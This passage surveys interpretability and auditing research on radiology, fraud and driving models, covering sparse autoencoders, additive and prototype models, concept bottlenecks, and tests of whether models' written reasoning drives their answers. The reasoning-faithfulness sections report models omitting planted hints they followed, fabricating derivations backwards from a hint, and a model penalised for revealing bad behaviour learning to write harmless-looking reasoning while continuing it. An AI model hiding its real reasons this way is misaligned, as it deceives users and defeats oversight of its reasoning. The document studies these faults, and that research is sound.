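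Even for the most successful feature, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. Across all the features, about 35% of reports did not change. For some features, more than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways, with almost no intended effect. One feature seemed to concern telephoning a doctor with urgent findings. When the researchers strengthened it, a report changed to include a small collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung.

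A description can predict when a feature is active without reliably indicating what the feature does. Bouzid and colleagues could not tell whether the problem came from the features, their descriptions or the method used to strengthen them. Whatever the cause, strengthening features is not yet a suitable way to correct a hospital's reports.

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked nine models questions about chest X-rays, then rephrased the questions without changing their meaning. A model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but yes when asked about a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Rephrasing changed between 3% and 37% of answers, depending on the model.

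They then applied a sparse autoencoder to one of the models, MedGemma 4B, and studied 158 changed answers. One feature tracked the question's framing. Removing its contribution fully reversed 15% of the changes. Holding the feature at a fixed value during normal use cut the rate of changed answers by 31%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

Rephrasing the questions revealed the fault, and the autoencoder located part of its cause and allowed a partial repair. But ordinary retraining also worked. After Sadanandan and Behzadan retrained a few of the model's layers, the rate of changed answers on a set of American X-rays fell from 6.7% to 4.2%, and accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.9%. The two repairs may not be exactly comparable, but a hospital that only wanted consistent answers would have good reason to ask for retraining first.

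The researchers found a more worrying fault with a much simpler test. When they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger MedGemma-27B still gave the same answer 85% of the time. It had changed its answers less often than MedGemma 4B when they rephrased the questions, but apparently this was partly because it relied little on the X-ray.

In pathology, researchers already knew that networks that read tissue slides are sensitive to the scanner that produced the image. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to repair this fault. They trained an autoencoder on prostate tissue from two scanners, found the features that best revealed which scanner had produced an image, and set them to zero. A simple classifier then used the remaining features to predict whether the patient's cancer would return within five years.

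The benefit was small. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the average score on four types of slide absent from training rose from 61.4 to 62.2, and the score on one of the four fell from 60.5 to 58.6. Even that average gain required Witte and colleagues to remove 3,500 of the 3,840 features, far more than a targeted repair would remove.

Driving models may be harder to audit this way. Panda and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders as a tool for examining Alpamayo, but their reported results come from simpler comparisons of its internal activity before and after an object was removed. In about one in six removals, the output changed noticeably even though the activity barely changed at the point where the language model passes information to the path planner. Anyone who looked for named features only at that point would miss those influences.

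The medical results are weak evidence about neural networks that detect payment fraud, which are in some ways easier to audit. Their inputs already have names, so a bank can change the device or the type of shop in thousands of past payments and run the network again, as long as the altered payments remain realistic. Repeating the test that exposed the COVID-19 networks is much harder, because it requires new cases with known answers and the bank has poor records of which payments it wrongly blocked.

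## Models designed to be readable from the start

The audits described so far all examined finished networks that were not designed to be readable, but engineers can instead build models that are. For tabular data, such as payment records, readable models are usually almost as accurate as older opaque models, though the newest neural networks outperform them by more. In models for images and video, the parts meant to be readable are often harder to interpret than they look.

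### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that decisions with serious consequences should not depend on an opaque model plus an explanation if a readable model could do the job.

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, particularly when the data come in tables whose columns have a natural meaning. Many engineers assume otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

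Rudin also suggests why accurate readable models might be common. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well. If this set of good models (the "Rashomon set") is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture, and Rudin accepts that finding the readable model can be computationally hard and take a lot of an expert's time.

The usual reply is that whether complex models are more accurate depends on the problem. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, agrees that complexity does not guarantee accuracy, but says complex models can be more accurate when the pattern is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it. X-rays and traffic seem to fit that description. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were only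 slightly more accurate, and another on public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains, because one that matched perfectly would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how it works. For example, if a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race, a rule based on race might reproduce most of its predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

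*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations back into predictors and measured how much accuracy they lost. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.900 for a readable additive model, and the explanations lost little accuracy. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that explanations are usually too inaccurate to trust, but it answers the race example less well, because a predictor can match the model's outputs while using different features.

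Rudin has two more practical objections. First, people who use an opaque model may not know which facts it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not consider how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it sensibly. A doctor with private knowledge of a patient has the same difficulty with an opaque diagnosis. Second, a model that needs many facts is prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130, so if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

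Rudin proposed that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Neither rule appears in the laws described earlier.

Companies often say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score is hard to game, because people should have to become better borrowers to improve it. That argument works for credit scoring but not for detecting stolen cards, though a bank could still use a readable model there and show it only to its own analysts.

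### Additive models and the asthma problem

An additive model draws one curve for each feature, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up. Some versions also include a few pairs of features:

total = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a small coloured grid for features i and j. When the model predicts a yes-or-no event, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability.

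An additive model without feature pairs calculates its prediction by adding one number per feature to a starting score, so an analyst can see how much each feature contributed. Suppose a bank's model starts at −4, which means a 1.8% chance of fraud. If a payment's amount adds 1.5 and its time of day adds 0.5, the total is −2 and the chance of fraud is 12%. The amount contributed three times as much as the time. Shapley values also give one number per feature, but the software has to make up values for missing features to calculate them.

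The standard example of why readability matters comes from American research in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a separate system that learned readable rules had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this pattern could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting, and chose a simpler, less accurate model.

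In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with additive models. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, and a larger dataset on patients who return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
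| Additive, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On the same pneumonia data, the old neural network had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, so it performed roughly as well as the additive models.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see it on the asthma graph and delete or redraw the graph. The model rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The heart-rate graph showed that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

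Someone who knew medicine had to spot the asthma pattern, and repairing it involves some guesswork. Few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how high the redrawn graph should be. An accuracy test won't help either, because the test patients received the same treatment and the faulty graph predicts their survival well. Caruana (2022) adds, in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the original model is correct for a health insurer predicting deaths under the usual care and needs repair only when doctors use it to choose the care.

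### How additive models compare on tables today

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated comparison of models on 51 tables of real data. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten tables out of eleven.

*TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings as of October 2026 for 38 tables where the task is to choose a category. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, is rated 1,302, and XGBoost, an opaque collection of decision trees, is rated 1,365. With that gap, the EBM should beat XGBoost on about 41% of tables, so Rudin's claim holds up well against this kind of opaque model.

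The EBM is much less accurate than the newest models. LimiX-2, which leads the ranking with a score of 1,929, is a foundation model, trained in advance to handle tables in general. The EBM should beat it on about one table in 38. XGBoost is almost as far behind, so the gap is between the newest models and nearly everything else.

A bank should be careful about applying this to fraud, because Erickson and colleagues left out tables that change over time and tables with more than 250,000 training rows. A bank's payment data is likely to fit both descriptions. TabAbax, itself a foundation model, can also use only a limited number of past rows for each prediction.

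*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) tested an EBM on 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The EBM caught 75.5% of the frauds in the test data, and 98.8% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. XGBoost caught 73.6%, and 97.6% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. The percentages imply about 110 frauds in the test data, so the EBM caught roughly two more. The two models therefore performed about equally well, which favors the EBM because it is also readable.

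However, a readable model also needs inputs that people can understand, and most of this model's inputs had been disguised. To protect customers, the data's publisher had replaced 28 of the 30 features with mathematical combinations of the originals, named V1 to V28. An analyst could see exactly how V17 raised a payment's score but could not explain to the customer what V17 meant.

The curves can also be hard to read even when the inputs have names. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that EBMs and similar models often learn shapes too irregular for an expert to check against what is known about the field. Koike's model allows only simple hill-like shapes for pairs of features. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models that include pairs of features.

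Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also warn that these models may be less interpretable than they seem. One problem is features that vary together. In the earlier example, where a foreign card and a foreign shipping address always appear together, an additive model could attribute the whole effect to the card, the whole effect to the address, or half to each, with the same accuracy on the bank's data. Its graphs would correctly describe the model in each case, but a reader could easily mistake them for facts about fraud.

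*XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to make a neural network for tabular data readable. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three. As with the radiology models, someone still has to name the features the autoencoder finds.

### Prototype networks

A pixel has no meaning by itself, so one curve per pixel would be useless. Rudin suggests copying how experts explain pictures to each other, by pointing at a part and saying what it resembles. A prototype network does this in four steps:

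1. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These are the prototypes.
2. When a new image arrives, the network searches it for the part most similar to each prototype.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.
4. It chooses the class with the highest total, and shows the user the matching parts side by side.

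Rudin reports that these prototype networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. The comparison with prototypes produces the answer, so the explanation isn't post hoc. A doctor could in principle see that a shadow on a new X-ray resembles a confirmed tumour from an old one.

The weak point of prototype networks is how they judge similarity. An ordinary deep network turns each image part into a list of numbers, and the prototype network compares the lists. Two parts may have similar lists for reasons a person can't see. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review, shows a bird image that a network scored between 0.960 and 0.993 for similarity to prototypes that may look quite different to a person. It calls the problem unresolved.

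*Birds look like cars* (2025) exploited this deliberately. It manipulated a prototype network so that it identified bird species by comparing them with parts of cars, and the network was still 85% accurate. Nobody would accept that explanation, but a wrong prototype that happened to show a bird would look fine. The same could happen with X-rays, where a doctor may see two similar white patches while the network responds to similar contrast. (Doctors can find such examples persuasive anyway, as experiments with clinicians show.)

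*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet, the original design, mostly learned low-level image features instead of recognisable parts, even without manipulation. Some of its prototypes showed background, and removing unhelpful prototypes made little difference.

Several prototypes may also settle on the same region, because training rewards whichever region best separates the classes. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) says that earlier designs discouraged this with penalties too mild to withstand the pressure to classify correctly. It builds the separation into the geometry of the network instead. That may spread the prototypes out, but it doesn't ensure that what the network scores as similar will seem similar to a person.

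### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network first detects findings that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those findings alone. For a chest X-ray, the findings might be "white area at the base of the lung" and "curved upper edge", and the diagnosis might be fluid around the lung. The second step is usually a simple weighted sum. Unlike with a heat map, a doctor who disagrees about a finding can correct it, and the network will recalculate the diagnosis.

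*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six such networks with an ordinary opaque one on three collections of photographs. Three of the six pass on only a yes or no for each concept, and the others pass on more detailed scores.

| Photographs | Opaque network | Detailed scores | Yes or no only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects with marked parts (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
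| Objects with marked parts (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

The middle row gives reason to doubt the apparent finding that networks with detailed scores can be readable with almost no loss of accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and when Alshami and colleagues gave a model the true yes-or-no answer for every concept, it reached only about 12%. The networks that scored 71% or more must therefore have used something other than whether each part was present.

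Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a network gives "fluid present" a score of 0.95 when a chest drain is visible and 0.85 when it isn't. A doctor reads both as "yes", but the second step can use the difference to detect the drain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a network encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it to predict "male". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. It also makes the doctor's corrections less reliable, because overwriting a score erases any other information encoded in it.

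*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for measuring leakage. One of them asks how much more the network's concept score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the network's score for the concept, c is the true value and y is the answer. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. A result of zero means the score adds no information.

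However, a good score does not always mean that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured 0.052 for the basic design and 0.002 for another called ECBM, where lower is better. ECBM scores so well because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so no extra information has to be encoded in them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs have a similar bypass, and that removing it can substantially reduce accuracy.

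The concepts a network outputs may not be based on what the image shows. Alshami and colleagues tested networks on artificial bird images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The networks recognised the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, worse than chance. They seem to have learned which attributes go with which species. In effect, such a network identifies the species first and then lists its usual attributes, the reverse of the intended order. A medical network that did this would list the textbook signs of a disease whether or not the patient had them.

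The simplest way to reduce leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, while Alshami and colleagues found almost none. The drawback, as the table shows, is that accuracy collapses when the list of concepts is too short.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested another repair by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer described the images. A network that relied on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. The new design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one leaked strongly. These tests used small everyday photographs, so a hospital would want to see the same result on X-rays.

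### Driving in stages

Driving has its own version of the bottleneck. A staged system, which engineers call modular, splits the work into steps with a readable result after each:

1. Detection turns the camera images into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will go.
3. Planning chooses a path that avoids them.

An end-to-end system uses one network trained to go from the images to the path. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the main advantage of staged systems is that engineers can find the part that failed, and crash investigators have used records from staged systems in this way. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) argues that end-to-end systems adapt better to messy situations and that, in simulation, they keep improving as engineers add data.

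This trade-off is much harder to measure for driving than for payments. Two fraud models can score the same recorded payment, but two driving systems that choose different paths soon face different traffic. A fair test needs a simulator or a great many real miles, and the result also depends on how much data and effort went into each system.

A driving network can be made easier to interpret without driving worse. *Interpretable Decision-Making* changed an end-to-end network so that its internal features were more varied and easier to interpret, and the modified network committed notably fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. The improvement may have come from the more varied features rather than from the interpretability.

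Engineers can read the results passed between stages, but each stage may itself be a deep network. If the earlier hypothetical car mistook a cyclist for a static sign, the record in a staged system would show "static sign", and engineers would know that the detector was at fault and the planner was not. To find out why the detector made the mistake, they would still need heat maps, altered images and the other methods for opaque networks.

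The list of objects can also be too short, as the list of concepts was for PartImageNet. If the detector outputs only "pedestrian, two metres from the kerb", the planner has no way to take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Engineers can add a category for that, but only once they have thought of it. They could also pass the detector's internal numbers to the planner, which would include details nobody had named, but then nobody could read everything the planner was using.

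## Tests of whether a model's written reasons drive its decision

Engineers can avoid a fixed list of concepts by having a model write out reasons in ordinary sentences. A medical language model can list the findings that point to a diagnosis. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, can write that it is keeping its distance because another vehicle is directly ahead. A patient or passenger can read these reasons, and they can name a specific finding, while a heat map only marks a location. But plausible reasons may not reflect what drove the model's decision, and researchers need experiments to find out whether they do.

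Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine and driving, since a fraud network normally outputs only a number.

### Two routes to an answer

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, calculating each from the input and everything it has written so far. Its written reasoning can therefore affect its answer. But the model still has access to the original question or image when it writes the answer, so it may base the answer directly on that input instead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning.

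Researchers look for the shortcut with intervention tests. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is therefore 30.

- **Deleting or replacing a step.** Researchers remove the line about the third side, or change the 13 to a 14, and let the model finish. If the answer is still 30, the model did not need that line.
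- **Planting a hint.** They add a false line to the question, such as "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". If the answer becomes 32 and the reasoning never mentions the added line, the reasoning has left out the real cause.
- **Changing the scene.** They alter what a camera sees and check whether the text and the decision change together. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should drive straight on once the tree is gone.

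### The case against trusting the text

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not an explanation. They want the answer to depend on each step and the text to include every critical cause, though not every calculation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but they apply this less strictly because a model's actual reasoning can be bad.

In many documented cases, a model's written reasons do not match how it reached its answer. In one, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose the numbers in between. In another set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also correct errors without saying so. For example,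 a model may calculate a triangle's third side as 16 and then use 13 in the next line.

Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these networks compute. A network does many calculations in parallel, several of which may lead to the same answer, and a single line of argument can describe only one of them. Training can make the problem worse. When developers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed bad behaviour, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to behave badly.

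Many researchers still assume that a model's written reasons reflect what it computes. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on written reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that about 22% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. So did 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems.

### The reply: incomplete is not the same as false

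Much of this case depends on hint tests. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests exaggerate the problem. Any short text has to leave things out, so if a model omits the hint but truthfully reports the rest of its reasoning, they would call the text incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small language models multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards one answer. The usual standard counts an explanation as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by that standard. They then replaced each of these explanations with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the text had been affecting those answers even though it omitted the hint. For example, a hint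 that a professor favours option B may lead a model to write a paragraph stressing the facts that support B, and that paragraph then leads it to choose B.

They also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled explanations that ended in the planted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the result for one question, and the score is the average over all questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model scored close to 0.9 with 16 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model could mention the hint but often didn't.

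That score is less reassuring than it seems, because a model can score 0.9 while leaving the hint out of seven explanations in eight, and a doctor normally reads only one. If 16 out of 128 explanations mention the hint, a random 16 of them will include at least one mention about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra explanations hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting instead of attributed to a professor.

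A simpler weakness is that the tests count an explanation as faithful only if it explicitly mentions the hint, so they can miss a paraphrase. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes this limitation in its own results.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need the text to reach the answer on hard problems, and that people can use it to watch for misbehaviour. Zaman and Srivastava show that a model's failure to mention a hint is poor evidence that the rest of the text is false. But for a doctor checking a single diagnosis, that omission may be what matters most.

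### Medical exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

For the deletion test, each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one of these quotes at a time and asked the question again. This changed only 10 to 12% of the answers, depending on the model. Because the test removes cited evidence rather than a reasoning step, it measures whether the model needed that evidence.

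The low figure is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it appears, because the clues in a medical question overlap. One question describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, pale skin, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the question still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so a good doctor would not change the diagnosis either. Removing one red light when a car faces two is a flawed test for the same reason.

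Redundancy can also exist inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, probably because it had memorized the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) likewise predicts that deletion will have little effect on problems a model can already solve, and these three models got 86 to 92% of the exam questions right. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that blacking out one phrase at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the cited evidence matters, and recommend removing several together.

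They put more weight on the finding that blacking out a phrase corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5 the rates were 31% and 5%. But ChatGPT-5 had got only eight questions wrong, so the 31% is based on very few cases. A model that is unsure of an answer might also change it after almost any edit.

The hint test gave a much clearer result. The researchers added a line stating that a particular option was correct when it was not:

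| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A keyword search counted the mentions of the hint and could have missed subtle ones. The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning, and short texts can leave things out. Still, Claude mentioned the hint half the time under the same limit, so there was room for it. Claude chose the hinted answer in 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned the hint.

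In a hospital, the hint might be a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter. A doctor who asked one of these models for a second opinion could get the same diagnosis back, supported by textbook reasoning and with no sign that it came from the letter. The doctor might then take the model's answer as independent confirmation of the wrong diagnosis.

Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, used to pick option B if the correct answer to every example question was B, and never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar trick, the three newer models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2% of cases. Results like these go out of date quickly, so a hospital should test the version it intends to use.

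### Using the text or deferring to it

When researchers edit a model's reasoning and the answer changes to match, the model may have used its reasoning, or it may have followed the inserted text only because it was there. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, two models that answer questions about medical images.

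They had a language model change one clinical detail in each piece of reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and work out what answer the edited text implied. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, because the answer has to change to the right thing. They then presented the same edited text in two ways. In one, the prompt labelled it as evidence and told the model to rely on it. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model only had to add the answer. These are the shares of answers that changed as the edit implied:

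| Edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| All edits, as outside evidence | 33% | 56% |
| All edits, as the model's own reasoning | 74% | 62% |
| Present or absent, as the model's own reasoning | 86% | 74% |
| Left or right, as the model's own reasoning | 17% | 47% |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. LLaVA-Med would look mostly unfaithful in a study that presented the edits as evidence, but mostly faithful in one that placed them in the model's own reasoning.

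Deference played a part only in MedGemma. Without the instruction to rely on the evidence, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed fell from 56% to 47%, while LLaVA-Med's did not fall. MedGemma was also slightly more likely to follow a note attributed to a senior radiologist than the same note attributed to a medical student. Calling the text "your own earlier finding" made LLaVA-Med much less likely to follow it, although the model usually followed the same text when the text replaced its reasoning.

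The models' weak response to left and right is worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. The figures come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but both models did badly. A radiologist who sees "left lung" in the reasoning can't assume that the answer depended on it.

This is good evidence that written reasoning can drive an answer. It does not show that the reasoning is complete, and it comes from two fairly small models. LLaVA-Med got only 57% of the yes-or-no questions right, and a model that reads images so poorly may depend more on text. Following the text is also a mixed blessing. Most of the edits presumably made the reasoning wrong, and when MedGemma received them as evidence its accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. (Whether radiologists read scans better with a model's written reasoning is a matter for experiments with clinicians.)

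### How a driving model can bypass its own text

In the Alpamayo models, a vision-language model processes the camera images and writes a sentence. A separate path decoder starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. The decoder receives both the image features and the internal record of the sentence, so the design doesn't force it to use the sentence.

Nvidia trained the model to make its written reasoning and its actions agree. The company's summary, *Alpamayo-R1*, reports that this training improved their consistency by 37%. It also reports that the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produces only a path, and that it responded in 99 milliseconds in a car.

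However, better driving does not show that the text is faithful. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. They had an annotator compare the text Alpamayo produced for 200 scenes before and after the final stage of training. The planned paths often improved even where the text was no better or had become worse.

Writing text before answering might help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which language models solved more problems when they could first write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The filler apparently let the network do more computation.

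### Three hundred runs of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips, with a different random seed each time. They then blurred the front camera's images, covered a tenth of the picture and ran the model again. In the 265 usable disturbed runs, the text and the path responded as follows:

- Both changed in 221 runs (83.4%).
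- Only the path changed in 38 runs (14.3%).
- Only the text changed in five runs (1.9%).
- Neither changed in one run (0.4%).

Mayumu and colleagues call the 38 runs silent failures, because anyone monitoring the text would have noticed nothing. Some may be harmless, since a sentence about keeping to the lane is still true if the car drives slightly further left.

The 221 runs in which both the text and the path changed are also weaker evidence of a connection than they appear. Changing only the random seed, with no disturbance, changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips, so the text and the path could have changed independently in the same run.

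The study's most alarming figure, 94 "missed pedestrians", counts cases where the model's one-sentence explanation mentioned no pedestrian although someone was near the car. Software identified these cases by searching the explanations for keywords and comparing the results with a list of people nearby. The model may have detected these people and left them out of its explanation. The list also covered everyone within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, including people on the pavement and people the car had already passed. Researchers would need an object-removal test to find out whether the model had detected a pedestrian.

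The keyword search also found that in 37.9% of the cases where the text mentioned stopping, the planned path did not end in a stop. This mismatch is harder to dismiss, although a car braking for a distant traffic light might still be moving when the planned path ends.

### Replacing the text while the car drives

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, compared the models Alpamayo R1, its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and ORION in the CARLA simulator. Before it plans a path, ORION answers three questions in writing, describing the scene, listing the important objects and stating what to do.

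The researchers first checked how often each model's text matched its driving. ORION's matched most often, on 74 to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car. This was partly because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while the action given in their text was still to slow down.

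ORION's text was much less accurate about the road itself. In some pedestrian scenarios, it mentioned nonexistent things 60 to 72% of the time, and near a red light it gave the right colour only 54% of the time. In a manual check, 14.3% of its texts contradicted themselves, compared with under 0.2% of Alpamayo's.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the text and kept the images the same. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the same procedure, and the path stayed practically identical. The table shows how much further (+) or less far (−) the car planned to travel on an empty city street, looking three seconds ahead for ORION and two for Alpamayo 1.5:

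| Replacement text | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m | −0.35 m |
| A stationary car is blocking the lane, so stop | – | −0.39 m |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m | – |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 m | +0.08 m |
| One of ORION's own texts, about keeping its speed | −0.43 m | – |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | – |
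| The word "depicts" over and over | −0.82 m | – |

The driving model ORION planned a longer path when given text about a pedestrian in its lane. When it drove with that text, it averaged 8.2 metres a second instead of its usual 6.5. It slowed down when given a text it had written itself about maintaining speed on a clear road. Shuffling the words into nonsense made almost no difference, and repeating the word "depicts" roughly doubled the effect. The text therefore affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. ORION's text and path had matched so well because both responded to the same images.

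Alpamayo 1.5's driving changed with the meaning of the text. Given the text about a stationary car, it had travelled 20 metres less than normal after about six seconds, roughly a third of the route. On a residential street, it got stuck in all four attempts while its text described nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that text with one about a clear road, it finished the route all four times.

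Alpamayo R1 moved in the same directions, but by only 4 to 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's larger shifts to the extra training it received to align its text with its actions. They may be right, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

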